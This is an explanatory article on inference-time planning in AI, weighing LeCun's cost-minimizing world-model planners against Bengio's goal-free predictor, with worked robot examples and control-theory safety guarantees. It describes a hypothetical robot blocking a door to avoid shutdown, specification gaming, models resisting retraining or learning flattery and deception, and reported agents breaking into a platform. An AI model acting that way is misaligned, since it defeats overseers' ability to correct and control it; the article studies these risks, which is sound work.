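# Optimization at inference time: does it make AI controllable or dangerous?

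## What is optimized when an AI acts, and why LeCun and Bengio disagree

Inference-time optimization is a search, while an AI system is running, for the output or action that scores best on some objective. A chess program does this when it examines thousands of possible continuations before it moves. Training-time optimization normally finishes before anyone uses the system. Engineers adjust a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors or raise a reward. Nearly all modern AI systems are trained this way, but only some also search when they act. Computer scientists disagree about whether that search makes a system easier to control or more dangerous. Yann LeCun thinks it makes a system controllable, because designers write the objective. Yoshua Bengio thinks strong optimization toward goals is itself the hazard, and he wants to build a system that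 makes predictions and has no goals of its own.

### One task, three designs

Suppose a household robot has to clear eight dirty dishes from a table and load them into the dishwasher.

The first design is a planner. It needs a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, reduce the idea to three terms in order: state, action, next state. It also needs a cost function, a rule that gives each state or plan a number, where lower is better. (Many researchers work with rewards instead; a reward is a cost with the sign reversed.) If s is the state, a the action and f the world model, then the planner computes

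s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

again and again for each candidate sequence of actions, adds up the cost of what it predicts, and carries out the cheapest sequence. The number of steps it looks ahead is its planning horizon.

Suppose the designers set a penalty of 10 points for every dish left on the table and 1 point for every minute of work. After noticing a problem, they add a penalty of 50 points for every dish that breaks or ends up in the rubbish.

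| Plan | Dishes left | Minutes | Cost as first written | Cost after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the dishwasher | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Sweep everything into the bin | 0 | 2 | 2 | 402 |
| Do nothing | 8 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Under the first cost function, the robot throws the dishes away. The search works correctly and finds the lowest-cost plan, but nobody wants that plan. Researchers call this misspecification, a gap between the objective as written or learned and what its designers want. The added term closes the gap here. LeCun calls this kind of term a guardrail cost.

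Suppose that the noise will bring someone into the kitchen after six minutes to switch the robot off. By then it will have loaded four dishes, so the cost will be 46, with 40 for the four dishes left on the table and 6 for the time. If the robot first spends a minute shutting and blocking the kitchen door, it can finish the job at a cost of 13, so the planner chooses to block the door. The cost has no term for staying switched on. Staying on is an instrumental subgoal, something pursued because it helps with another goal. This result requires a world model that predicts the interruption and a horizon long enough to include it. With a horizon of three minutes, blocking the door would only delay the loading, so the planner goes straight to the dishes.

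A learned policy handles the same kitchen without comparing plans, using a network that maps the camera image directly to an arm movement. Engineers might train it on recordings of people clearing tables, or by reinforcement learning, where the robot tries many actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers call such a policy amortized because training does the computation in advance that search would do when the robot acts. If the engineers rewarded it with the flawed score, it may well throw the dishes away too, and they can't fix that by correcting a line of code. They have to discover the behavior by watching the robot, then retrain it.

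In the third design, a predictor only answers questions. Someone asks how likely it is that a dish will break if the robot sweeps the table into the bin, and the predictor returns 0.98. Nothing happens to the dishes until a person or a scaffold (ordinary program code that calls a model and determines how its answers are used) acts on that number. But a scaffold could ask about a thousand plans and carry out the one with the best forecast, in which case the predictor and scaffold together would be a planner.

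A system can also fall between a policy and a planner. A plain large language model, a network trained on text to predict the next word or word fragment, is a policy, and LeCun and Manyika agree that it does no search. But many developers now have the model write a large number of candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. LeCun counts this as very primitive search. Picking the better of two answers hardly changes the output, but picking the best of ten thousand can change it a great deal. The optimization strength is the distance between the choice made with search and the choice made without it.

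### The two programmes

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, notes that he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, which is still used in phone cameras and driver-assistance systems, and later spent 12 years at Meta. He left to start AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) with a reported $1 billion in seed money, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The company is building models of the physical world, known as world models. In LeCun's preferred method, the network learns an abstract representation of what it observes, leaving out details nobody could predict, and makes predictions within that representation instead of pixel by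 pixel. With a good enough world model, a system can plan the actions that lead to a desired state, including in situations its training never covered. He expects people to direct such systems the way a professor directs research assistants, even assistants cleverer than the professor.

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The governments of Canada and Germany added CAN$300 million in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero is developing what Bengio calls the Scientist AI, which is built around a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is given the evidence. Its training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses the answer. One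 intended use is to estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI will cause harm, so that the surrounding code can block the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio's guardrail therefore checks what comes out of the search, whereas LeCun's is a term inside it. The programme is still partly a specification. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that turns raw text into suitable training data.

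### The two arguments

LeCun presented his design at Harvard in March 2024. In LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, the lecture's slides, the case comes to this:

1. An objective-driven system acts only by searching for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
2. Its designers write the cost, and they include guardrail terms that the system cannot alter.
3. So the designers control what the system does, and they can make it safe by design, without relying on later fine-tuning (extra training on examples of good behaviour).

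The first premise is nearly true by construction. The second is true of only part of the machine, because the cost module in the same slides also contains a critic, a trainable network that estimates future cost. LeCun would let reinforcement learning adjust the critic when plans turn out badly. The larger problem is the step to the conclusion. The argument needs designers to get the behaviour they meant, and determining what a system does doesn't guarantee that. The designers of the dish robot determined its behaviour, including what it did with the bin, without getting what they meant.

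Bengio's argument starts from that difference. He has made it in several places, and its parts fit together as follows:

1. Any goal a machine has, whether someone wrote it or the machine acquired it in training, departs in places from what people want.
2. The better a system searches, the more reliably it finds the places where the departure pays.
3. For almost any goal, it helps to stay in operation, to keep the goal unchanged and to gain control over one's surroundings.
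4. So a capable enough goal-directed system will tend to cause harm that nobody asked for, and to resist the people who try to correct it.

The second and third premises are most explicit in Bengio's September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Bengio describes a trained agent as an approximate search for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and adds that a larger model, trained for longer, searches better. "Goal-directed" here means only that a system's outputs depend on the outcomes they are expected to bring about. Bengio says that words such as "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness. The part about keeping the goal unchanged comes from an earlier talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), where Bengio pointed out that a system with goals has a reason to prevent any retraining that would overwrite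 them.

How much the third premise proves depends on the word "helps". Blocking the door helped the dish robot because it added few points to the plan's total cost, and the designers had set no penalty for obstructing a person. With a 50-point penalty, the same plan has a cost of 63, against 46 for accepting the interruption, so the robot lets itself be switched off. LeCun can fairly say that this is his method at work. Bengio can answer that the designers have penalized only one way of avoiding the switch, and that a stronger search will look through all the others. A mistake over dishes also does little harm and is easy to notice, so designers can keep correcting the cost function until it is right, but Bengio's conclusion is about systems that have become good enough to prevent the next correction.

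### Why both distrust language models

Both men regard today's language models as unsafe, for nearly opposite reasons. LeCun's complaint is that they have no objective when they run. They reproduce patterns from their training data, so a designer has nothing to set except more training, and fine-tuning covers only the questions somebody thought to include. LeCun also gave a formula. If every word fragment carries a probability e of taking the answer off the set of correct ones, then an answer n fragments long is correct with probability

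P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e at 1 per cent and n at 500, that is about 0.7 per cent. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. It is a poor guide to current systems because models can reread and repair their own work, and because it doesn't account for picking the best of many attempts. LeCun has softened one of his claims. In 2024 he said that nobody could make these models non-toxic, but in Seoul in October 2026 he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, according to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026).

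Bengio argues that these models are a problem because they have goals that nobody chose. People wrote the training text in pursuit of their own aims, and a network that learns to imitate the text picks up some of those aims. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever human raters approve of, a vague target that a model can also meet through flattery or deception. Bengio and colleagues call the result learned implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect from the system's output. On this account, a language model can be an optimizer without a visible search procedure. LeCun's distinction between systems that plan and systems that react would then matter less than it seems to, because training can produce a policy that behaves much like a planner.

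In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly built containment. Bengio, writing about that summer's incidents, instead described agents that coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. LeCun's explanation blames people, but it is hard to reconcile with his larger case. If the agents did as they were told and still broke in, their instructions left out something that the people who wrote them cared about, which is misspecification, Bengio's first premise.

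LeCun and Bengio both want to avoid leaving a system's aims hidden in a network's weights. LeCun wants the objective written down as a separate module. Bengio and colleagues want whatever agency a system needs to be in explicit scaffold code that people can audit, with the predictor checking it. They disagree about whether a written objective is safe to optimize hard.

### What would decide between them

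Much depends on how good the cost is. Points for dishes are easy to write but, as the bin showed, also easy to get wrong. An objective for an assistant that manages someone's money and correspondence is far harder to get right. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of the paper behind the Harvard lecture, argues that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone first solves a hard open problem in the built-in part of the objective, called the intrinsic cost.

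Even with a perfect cost function, an AI can cause harm if its world model is wrong. The planner scores predicted states, so if the model wrongly predicts that plates survive a fall into the bin, a penalty for breakage won't stop the AI from dropping them there. LeCun's design can allow for uncertainty by planning for the worst of several predicted outcomes, which works as long as the true outcome is among them.

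The outcome also depends on how hard the system searches. A planner that compares three ways of carrying plates may never come across the bin, while one that compares a million sequences probably will. Whether more search improves or ruins the result depends on how the errors in the cost function are distributed, which isn't covered in either LeCun's or Bengio's argument.

The horizon matters in a similar way, since the dish robot had a reason to block the door when it looked twelve minutes ahead but not when it looked only three. But short horizons also rule out much of what LeCun wants planners for. His example in the lecture is a trip from an office in New York to Paris, which a system would have to break down into a taxi, an airport and a flight.

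Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can forecast what agents will do, and even what its own answers will cause, without choosing those answers for their effects. If they are right, a system can be highly capable and have no reason to block any door. But their guarantee covers only the predictor, and they acknowledge that it does not stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent. The scaffold that queries the predictor about a thousand plans and carries out the best one is such an agent, and it also needs a cost function.

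## How a cost-minimizing planner chooses its actions

The design in LeCun's Harvard lecture comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper he posted in June 2022. The paper divides an agent into six modules. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a representation of the present state. The world model and the cost module work as they did in the dish robot, and an actor proposes actions. A short-term memory stores states along with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. Every module is differentiable, so a computer can work out how a small change in any module's output would change the final cost.

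The cost module has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost. Designers write it, and LeCun insists that no later learning may change it. His examples for a robot include overloaded limbs, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, but also social drives, such as a cost that falls when people praise the robot. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which predicts the intrinsic costs still to come. To train it, the system takes an old state from memory together with the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic until its prediction matches. Both parts are weighted sums of smaller terms. For the intrinsic cost,

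IC(s) = u1·IC1(s) + u2·IC2(s) + …

and the configurator sets the weights u1, u2 and so on, which lets the agent concentrate on different things at different times.

LeCun argues that specifying an objective is easier and less brittle than programming behaviour directly. A programmed routine fails when something unexpected gets in its way, whereas a system with an objective can search for another way to reach it.

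### The planning loop

LeCun calls planning Mode-2. One round goes as follows:

1. Perception encodes the latest observation as a state s(0).
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions a(0), …, a(T−1).
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t)), using each prediction as the input for the next.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores: F = C(s(1)) + … + C(s(T)).
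5. The actor changes the actions so as to lower F, and steps 3 and 4 run again until it has found a cheap sequence.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and returns to step 1.

Control engineers have used this kind of loop for decades under the name model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the world model and part of the cost are learned, whereas engineers traditionally wrote them as equations.

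There are two common ways to do step 5. In gradient-based search, the computer calculates how F would change if each action changed slightly, and moves every action a little in the direction that lowers F:

a(t) ← a(t) − η · ∂F/∂a(t)

Here η is a small step size. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the derivative by working backwards from the cost through the world model. Training adjusts the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the actions change. This works well when the cost varies smoothly, but badly when a tiny change in an action can sharply change the cost, as when a gripper either catches the rim of a cup or just misses it.

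The cross-entropy method needs no derivatives, but it requires a very large number of predictions. The computer draws several hundred action sequences at random from a bell curve, runs each through the world model, and keeps the few with the lowest cost. It then centres the bell curve on their average, resets its width to match their spread, and draws again. After several rounds, it returns the centre of the curve as the plan.

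Step 6 makes the loop workable even with a mediocre world model. In step 3 the model builds on its own predictions, so an error in one prediction carries over into the next and usually grows. If a robot carried out ten actions without looking, those errors would accumulate. If it looks again after each action, the new observation replaces the predicted state, and the next plan starts from where the robot really is. But replanning can't undo a spill, and it doesn't help much if the model makes the same mistake every time.

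Mode-1 skips the loop and uses a learned policy, a(0) = A(s(0)). LeCun's agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one demanding task at a time, but it can run several policies at once. A policy can learn by copying the plans Mode-2 finds, and it can give Mode-2's search a good first guess.

### Changing one cost term

Suppose an office robot has to deliver a parcel to a desk four squares away on a tiled floor, and the first two squares of the direct route are wet from mopping. The robot moves one square at a time, never diagonally. The planner assigns each predicted state a cost of one point for every square left to the desk, plus a weight u if the robot is on a wet square. It predicts six steps ahead and compares three plans.

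| Plan | Squares still to go after each step | Wet squares crossed | Cost with u = 0 | Cost with u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| Around the wet floor | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Stay put | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

With u at 0 the robot walks across the wet floor, and with u at 10 it goes around. The world model predicts the same states in both cases, and only the scoring differs. Changing behavior this way, without retraining, is the core of LeCun's claim that such systems are steerable.

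The size of the weight also matters. With a weight of 4 points, the direct route would cost 14, so the robot would still cross the wet floor. If furniture blocked the detour and the weight were 10, the robot would stay where it was, because staying costs 24 and crossing costs 26.

The change also works only if the planner looks far enough ahead, because the detour begins with a step away from the desk. A planner with a horizon of one step compares 5 points for stepping sideways with 4 for staying put, so it stays, and it stays again each time it replans. LeCun's critic is meant to solve this problem by predicting the costs that come after the first step. If its predictions are correct, the totals are 5 + 10 = 15 for stepping sideways and 4 + 15 = 19 for staying put, so the robot steps sideways.

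But the critic learned its predictions from past costs. Suppose it did so before wet floors carried a penalty. It then predicts that a robot at the starting square has only 6 points of cost ahead of it, by the direct route. Waiting now seems to cost 4 + 6 = 10, while stepping sideways still costs 15 and stepping onto the wet floor costs 13 + 3 = 16. The robot waits every round because the critic keeps predicting a 6-point crossing that is no longer available. So editing a cost term changes a planner's behavior immediately only to the extent that the planner relies on explicit prediction. Where it relies on a critic, the critic must learn the new costs too, and planners need critics most on long tasks.

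### Planning toward a picture

Researchers have built the central part of this design. LeCun's preferred kind of world model, which predicts within an abstract representation, is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a predictor takes an embedding and an action and predicts the next embedding. To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished result. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, for example, use the cost

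C = ‖ẑ(H) − z(goal)‖²

where ẑ(H) is the embedding the model predicts at the end of the plan and z(goal) is the embedding of the picture. The planner looks for actions after which the world should resemble the picture.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes this kind of planner on real robot arms. Its developers trained an encoder on 22 million videos and images, froze it, and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm, paired with the arm's movements. They tested the system, V-JEPA 2-AC, in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. It moved the arm to the right place in every trial. It picked up a cup and put it down where the goal picture showed it in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent.

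Planning was slow, and in the timed tests it looked only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 centimetres. To choose each action, the cross-entropy method tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. The developers also ran the same planning loop with Cosmos, a model that generates video, which took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's case for predicting embeddings instead of pictures, but the comparison of success rates isn't quite even because Cosmos had only a tenth as many candidates to choose from.

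People had also done the difficult part of the planning. For pick-and-place, the developers supplied two extra pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and the system switched from one picture to the next on a fixed schedule. Without them, a short-sighted planner has the same trouble as the robot at the wet floor, because moving the arm to fetch the cup can make the scene look less like the final picture before it looks more like it.

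### Plans made of subgoals

Looking further ahead in small steps takes a lot of computation. With ten options at each step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps and a hundred billion billion of twenty. Prediction errors also grow. In 2022, LeCun proposed hierarchical planning to address this. A high-level planner works in large steps, and its "actions" are conditions that a lower-level planner treats as goals and finds the detailed movements to achieve.

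*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduces a two-level planner of this kind, HWM. Let z be the present embedding, g the embedding of the goal picture, F1 a world model that predicts small steps and F2 one that predicts large steps. The planner first finds the large steps m that minimize

‖F2(z, m) − g‖

and takes the first state that F2 predicts along this route as a subgoal. It then finds the small movements a that minimize

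‖F1(z, a) − subgoal‖

It carries out the start of those movements and plans again. On a real robot arm, with one goal picture and no help along the way, the results were:

| System | Pick and place, cup | Pick and place, box | Open or close a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| HWM, two levels | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with hand-made subgoals | 80% | 80% | not tested |
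| π0.5-DROID, a learned policy | 68% | 36% | not tested |

Each pick-and-place figure for the planners comes from 50 trials. The row with hand-made subgoals is the most informative because it uses the same world model that scored zero. The model could predict these tasks well enough, but the search couldn't find a plan without help. HWM recovered most of the difference by producing its own subgoals. The learned policy did about as well with the cup and worse with the box, after training on far more data. It took its instructions in words, so its task was slightly different, but its score shows that a robot can move a cup without explicit planning.

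Hierarchy helps more as the goal gets further away. In Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, a one-level planner succeeded 84 per cent of the time when the goal was 25 time steps away and 17 per cent when it was 75 steps away. A two-level planner succeeded 89 and 61 per cent of the time. The subgoals also have to be ones the low-level planner can reach. With a richer set of large steps to choose from, HWM's high-level planner often found valid routes whose subgoals the low-level planner couldn't reach.

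HWM uses the same kind of embedding at both levels, whereas LeCun's 2022 design called for more abstract representations higher up. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, implements a version of that design with up to four levels trained together, each predicting further ahead than the one below. In a simulation where a four-legged "ant" has to walk through a maze, the higher levels kept the ant's position and discarded the pose of its legs. Three levels raised success from 18 to 73 per cent and used less computation. Adding a fourth lowered success to 63 per cent, and in Push-T even three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

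Zhang and colleagues kept the ant's low-level world model fixed, planned on one level, and changed only the representation in which the planner measured distance to the goal. For every model they tested, at least one of the more abstract representations raised the success rate. In the most detailed representation, the distance hardly varied until the ant was close to the goal, so it gave gradient-based search little guidance. In the abstract ones, the distance fell steadily as the ant moved along the corridors toward the goal. This shows that a new cost can change what a planner achieves without changing its predictions, although here the better cost was learned in training rather than written by a designer.

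Slow planning is becoming less of an obstacle, at least in simulation. Maes and colleagues' model has only 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than planners built on large pretrained vision models. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) reports planning times of about 10 to 17 milliseconds, with at least 99 per cent success on two simple simulated tasks. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) combines LeCun's two modes by using one network both to propose likely actions and to predict their results, so the search starts from sensible candidates. Success rose from 28.6 per cent with earlier JEPA planners to 89.7 per cent on tasks that involve contact with objects, and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent when the goal was 100 steps away.

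### What is still missing

These planners all use model-predictive control with a learned world model, which is the central part of Mode-2. The robot acts differently when given a different goal picture, without retraining, so LeCun's claim of steerability holds in this simple form. The rest of the 2022 architecture is mostly absent. The planners minimize a single cost, the distance to the goal, and have no list of intrinsic costs and no critic to predict them. V-JEPA 2-AC does have a hand-set limit on the size of each movement, but its developers added it because the model had rarely encountered larger movements in training.

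Adding a term for wet floors to such a system would take more than a line of code. An embedding has no entry labelled "wet". Developers would have to train a detector to read wetness from the embedding, which is possible only if the encoder kept that information. Nor does closeness between embeddings guarantee that two situations are alike in the ways people care about. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested planners trained with three common methods and found that all three mixed upright and tipped cups together in the embedding space. With the goal forty steps away, planning failed in 38 to 52 per cent of trials in the cup task. (A guardrail cost depends on the same embeddings.)

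The time spans are also very short. HWM's high-level model was trained on clips of at most four seconds, while the trip from New York to Paris in LeCun's lecture takes most of a day and depends on other people. For such cases, the world model in his design predicts several possible futures, and their number multiplies with every step. The planners above predict only one future for each sequence of actions. H-JEPA's results on real-robot data come from comparing its plans with recorded human ones, and Zhang and colleagues list controlling a physical robot as a next step.

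The largest gap in the design is the configurator, which is supposed to break a task into subgoals and set the weights of the cost terms. In the full design, it would therefore control much of the agent's behavior. LeCun called it the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and left open how it could learn to do this. He also warned that if it could adjust the intrinsic cost in complicated ways, the agent's basic drives, including its safety terms, might become hard to control. He would give it more freedom over the critic, the part of the cost that designers don't write.

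## What guardrail costs can and cannot guarantee

In a February 2026 post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun wrote that an objective-driven system "by construction" must fulfil the goal people give it and abide by its safety constraints. Whether that follows depends partly on whether guardrails enter the calculation as costs or as constraints. A search can accept a high cost in one term if it saves more in another, but it must reject any plan that breaks a constraint. LeCun describes guardrails both ways in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), his slides for an April lecture at Brown University. One slide attaches a guardrail cost to every predicted state and a task cost to the last one, while another describes guardrail objectives as a way to implement safety constraints.

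### Penalties and constraints

Suppose an office robot should stay at least a metre away from people. Plan A takes it past a seated person at half a metre, so the violation is 0.5. Plan B goes the long way round. With a penalty, the planner minimizes

task cost + λ × violation

where λ is a weight that the designers choose.

| Plan | Task cost | Violation | Total with λ = 4 | Total with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
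| A, past the person | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| B, the long way round | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The robot takes the long way only if 2 + 0.5λ is more than 5, so λ has to exceed 6. In general, λ has to exceed the task cost that the unsafe plan saves, divided by the size of its violation. A plan that saved the same 3 points by passing only 0.1 metres too close would need a λ above 30. A weight that worked in every test can therefore fail in a new building if a small violation there saves a lot of time.

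With a hard constraint, the planner minimizes the task cost among plans whose violation is zero. That excludes plan A however much it saves.

The shape of the penalty also affects whether a robot stays out of a forbidden zone. Engineers often square the violation because gradient-based search works better on smooth costs. If every metre inside the zone saves the robot 6 points, a penalty of λ points per metre keeps it out when λ is above 6. With a squared penalty, a violation of v metres changes the total by −6v + λv², which is lowest at v = 3/λ. With λ = 100, the robot goes 3 centimetres into the zone, and no finite λ brings that to zero. Designers who know this can make the zone 3 centimetres wider to compensate.

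LeCun's 2022 architecture looks more like a penalty, because its intrinsic cost is a weighted sum. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that he left the guardrail terms unspecified, but if a guardrail is one term in that sum, the configurator controls λ. Suppose the configurator doubles the weight on the task because a delivery is urgent. Plan A's cost is now 4 + 0.5λ and plan B's is 10, so the threshold rises from 6 to 12. A guardrail weight of 10, which previously kept the robot away from the person, is now too low to do so.

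LeCun's slides also describe planning as Lagrangian optimization, a method that can bridge the two approaches. It gives each constraint a weight, λ, and adjusts it until the constraint holds. In the classical version from control engineering, the constraint is that every state must follow from the one before it. Engineers can set a guardrail's weight in the same way instead of guessing it. The search starts with λ at 0 and picks plan A, which violates the guardrail. It then raises λ and tries again until λ passes 6 and it picks plan B.

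Sometimes no plan satisfies a hard constraint. If someone walks up and stands half a metre from the robot, even standing still breaks the rule, and the search finds no plan. The designers need a fallback, such as backing away slowly. Many engineers instead "soften" the constraint by allowing violations but penalizing them heavily, so that the planner picks the smallest violation available. This brings back the problem of deciding how large the penalty should be.

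The search can also break a constraint that all its candidates satisfied. The cross-entropy method returns the average of the best plans it has found. If half of them pass a person on the left and half on the right, the average plan goes through the person. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but a designer who wants a guarantee needs the program to check the final plan too.

### A guarantee with three conditions

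Now suppose the world model wrongly predicts that plan A keeps the robot a full metre away. Plan A's predicted violation is zero, so its total is 2 for any λ, and the hard constraint also permits it. Both planners choose A, and the robot passes half a metre too close.

A guarantee therefore needs conditions on more than the search. Let g(s) be the guardrail, which accepts a state s if g(s) ≤ 0. The conditions are:

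1. Coverage: g(s) > 0 for every state that people would count as harmful.
2. Prediction: at every step of the plan, the real state matches the predicted one.
3. Search: the system carries out a plan only if g accepts every predicted state in it.

If the third condition holds, g accepts every predicted state. If the second also holds, the real states match the predicted ones, so g accepts them too. If the first holds as well, no state that g accepts is harmful, so the plan causes no harm within its horizon.

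LeCun's construction can guarantee only the third condition, because the first depends on the designers and the second on the world model's training. That guarantee is still useful, since fine-tuning a language model on examples of good behaviour gives no comparable proof. After an accident with a planner, engineers can also check which condition failed.

The prediction condition is stricter than it needs to be, because designers can add a margin. If the model misplaces people by at most 0.2 metres, the planner can keep a predicted distance of 1.2 metres. More generally, if the prediction is off by at most ε, and g changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, it is enough to require

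g(predicted state) ≤ −L × ε

But the margin has to grow with the length of the plan. If the error is 0.05 metres per step, the margin reaches half a metre after ten steps, and many corridors become too narrow for the robot to plan a route through. The margin also has to cover the worst error, whereas tests of a learned model usually report the average error.

LeCun told Manyika that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. A planner could then use wide margins where its model is poor and narrow ones elsewhere. But he also said that a system should try actions whose outcome it is unsure about to correct its model, much as infants throw toys from a highchair to watch them fall. A guardrail with proper margins would forbid many of those experiments, at least near people or anything breakable, so developers would need to run them in a simulator or somewhere a mistake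 does little damage.

Coverage is even harder when the state is an embedding. If two situations have the same embedding, as the upright and tipped cups described earlier could, no guardrail can accept one and reject the other.

### What control theory adds

Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the planning horizon. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second toward a wall 14 metres away needs 10 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second. If the planner checks only the next half second, it finds no collision at full speed and lets the car continue. Half a second later the car is 9 metres from the wall and can't stop in time, although every plan satisfied the constraint.

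Control engineers have several remedies. In constrained model-predictive control, they can require each plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe. For a car at distance d and speed v, that means d ≥ v²/10. Driving on at full speed would end at 9 metres when the car needs 10, so the planner rejects it and brakes. Once the planner has a safe plan, it will always have another, because at each step it can follow the rest of the previous plan and brake at the end.

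Reachability analysis finds all such states directly. Let ℓ(s) be the distance to failure, with negative values meaning that failure has happened. For each starting state, engineers compute

V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(s(t))]

which is the closest the system comes to failure when it does its best to avoid it. At 12 metres from the wall, the car can stop with 2 metres to spare, so V = 2. At 9 metres, V = −1, so no policy can help. The states with V ≥ 0 form the safe set. The usual way to compute V uses a grid, which becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. With a hundred values for each of three variables, there are a million cells, but ten variables already give a hundred billion billion. An embedding can have hundreds.

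A control barrier function replaces the long calculation with a test of the next step. Engineers choose a function h that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside, and allow an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state)

for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.25, a car whose h is 4 must keep it at 3 or more after one step and at 2.25 or more after two, so h never falls below zero. The difficult part is finding an h for which some allowed action always exists. Distance to the wall won't do, because close to the wall the test would demand harder braking than the car can deliver. The function d − v²/10 takes the brakes into account.

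The guarantees from all these methods depend on assumptions. Engineers need a motion model with a known limit on its errors, sensors that measure the system's state well enough, and a limit on what other people and vehicles might do. The system also has to start inside the safe set. Finally, somebody has to define failure. Control theory can extend the guarantee beyond the planning horizon and allow for prediction errors, but it assumes that this definition covers every failure that matters.

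### A guardrail trained on consequences

Engineers often package these ideas as a safety filter, a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. *Safety Implications* similarly proposed checking the plans of LeCun's agent for catastrophic states before the agent carries them out. Pandya, Bland and colleagues built a filter called ReGuard for agents based on language models and described it in *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

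ReGuard works from the agent's latent state z, an encoding of what the agent has observed and done so far. In the theory behind it, z is in the safe set if some policy can prevent failure in the real world from then on. If z fits several real situations, that policy must prevent failure in all of them. If a tipped cup and an upright one had the same embedding, this rule would be cautious, but it would also rule out a good deal of harmless behaviour.

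Pandya and colleagues couldn't compute V on a grid, so they trained a small language model to estimate it by reinforcement learning in a simulator. For each action a, the model learns Q(z, a), an estimate of how close the system will come to failure if it takes that action and then does its best to recover. If Q is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the same model supplies a safer one. The model trains on outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, without labels for acceptable text.

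In the main test, a simulated car had to get past obstacles using only written descriptions of its surroundings. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail's recovery policy drive the whole way.

| Who or what chose the steering | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
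| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the guardrail with full information. The two OpenAI models weren't trained for the task, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones, so the comparison gives little idea of what a model without training for the task could do now. ReGuard's accuracy in judging individual actions matters more for a guarantee. It had cleared as safe 44 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery policy then failed to save the car. It overestimated its ability to recover, and such an error breaks the guarantee even if the definition of a collision is perfect.

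Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter on three language models of different sizes, without retraining it for each. It raised the success rate more than any alternative they tried. One alternative was a classifier that stopped the car if it predicted that the next action would cause a crash. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it stopped the car, and a real car can't stop instantly. Giving the classifier a good recovery policy hardly helped because its warnings came too late. As with the car 9 metres from the wall, a crash can already be unavoidable when the next action still looks safe.

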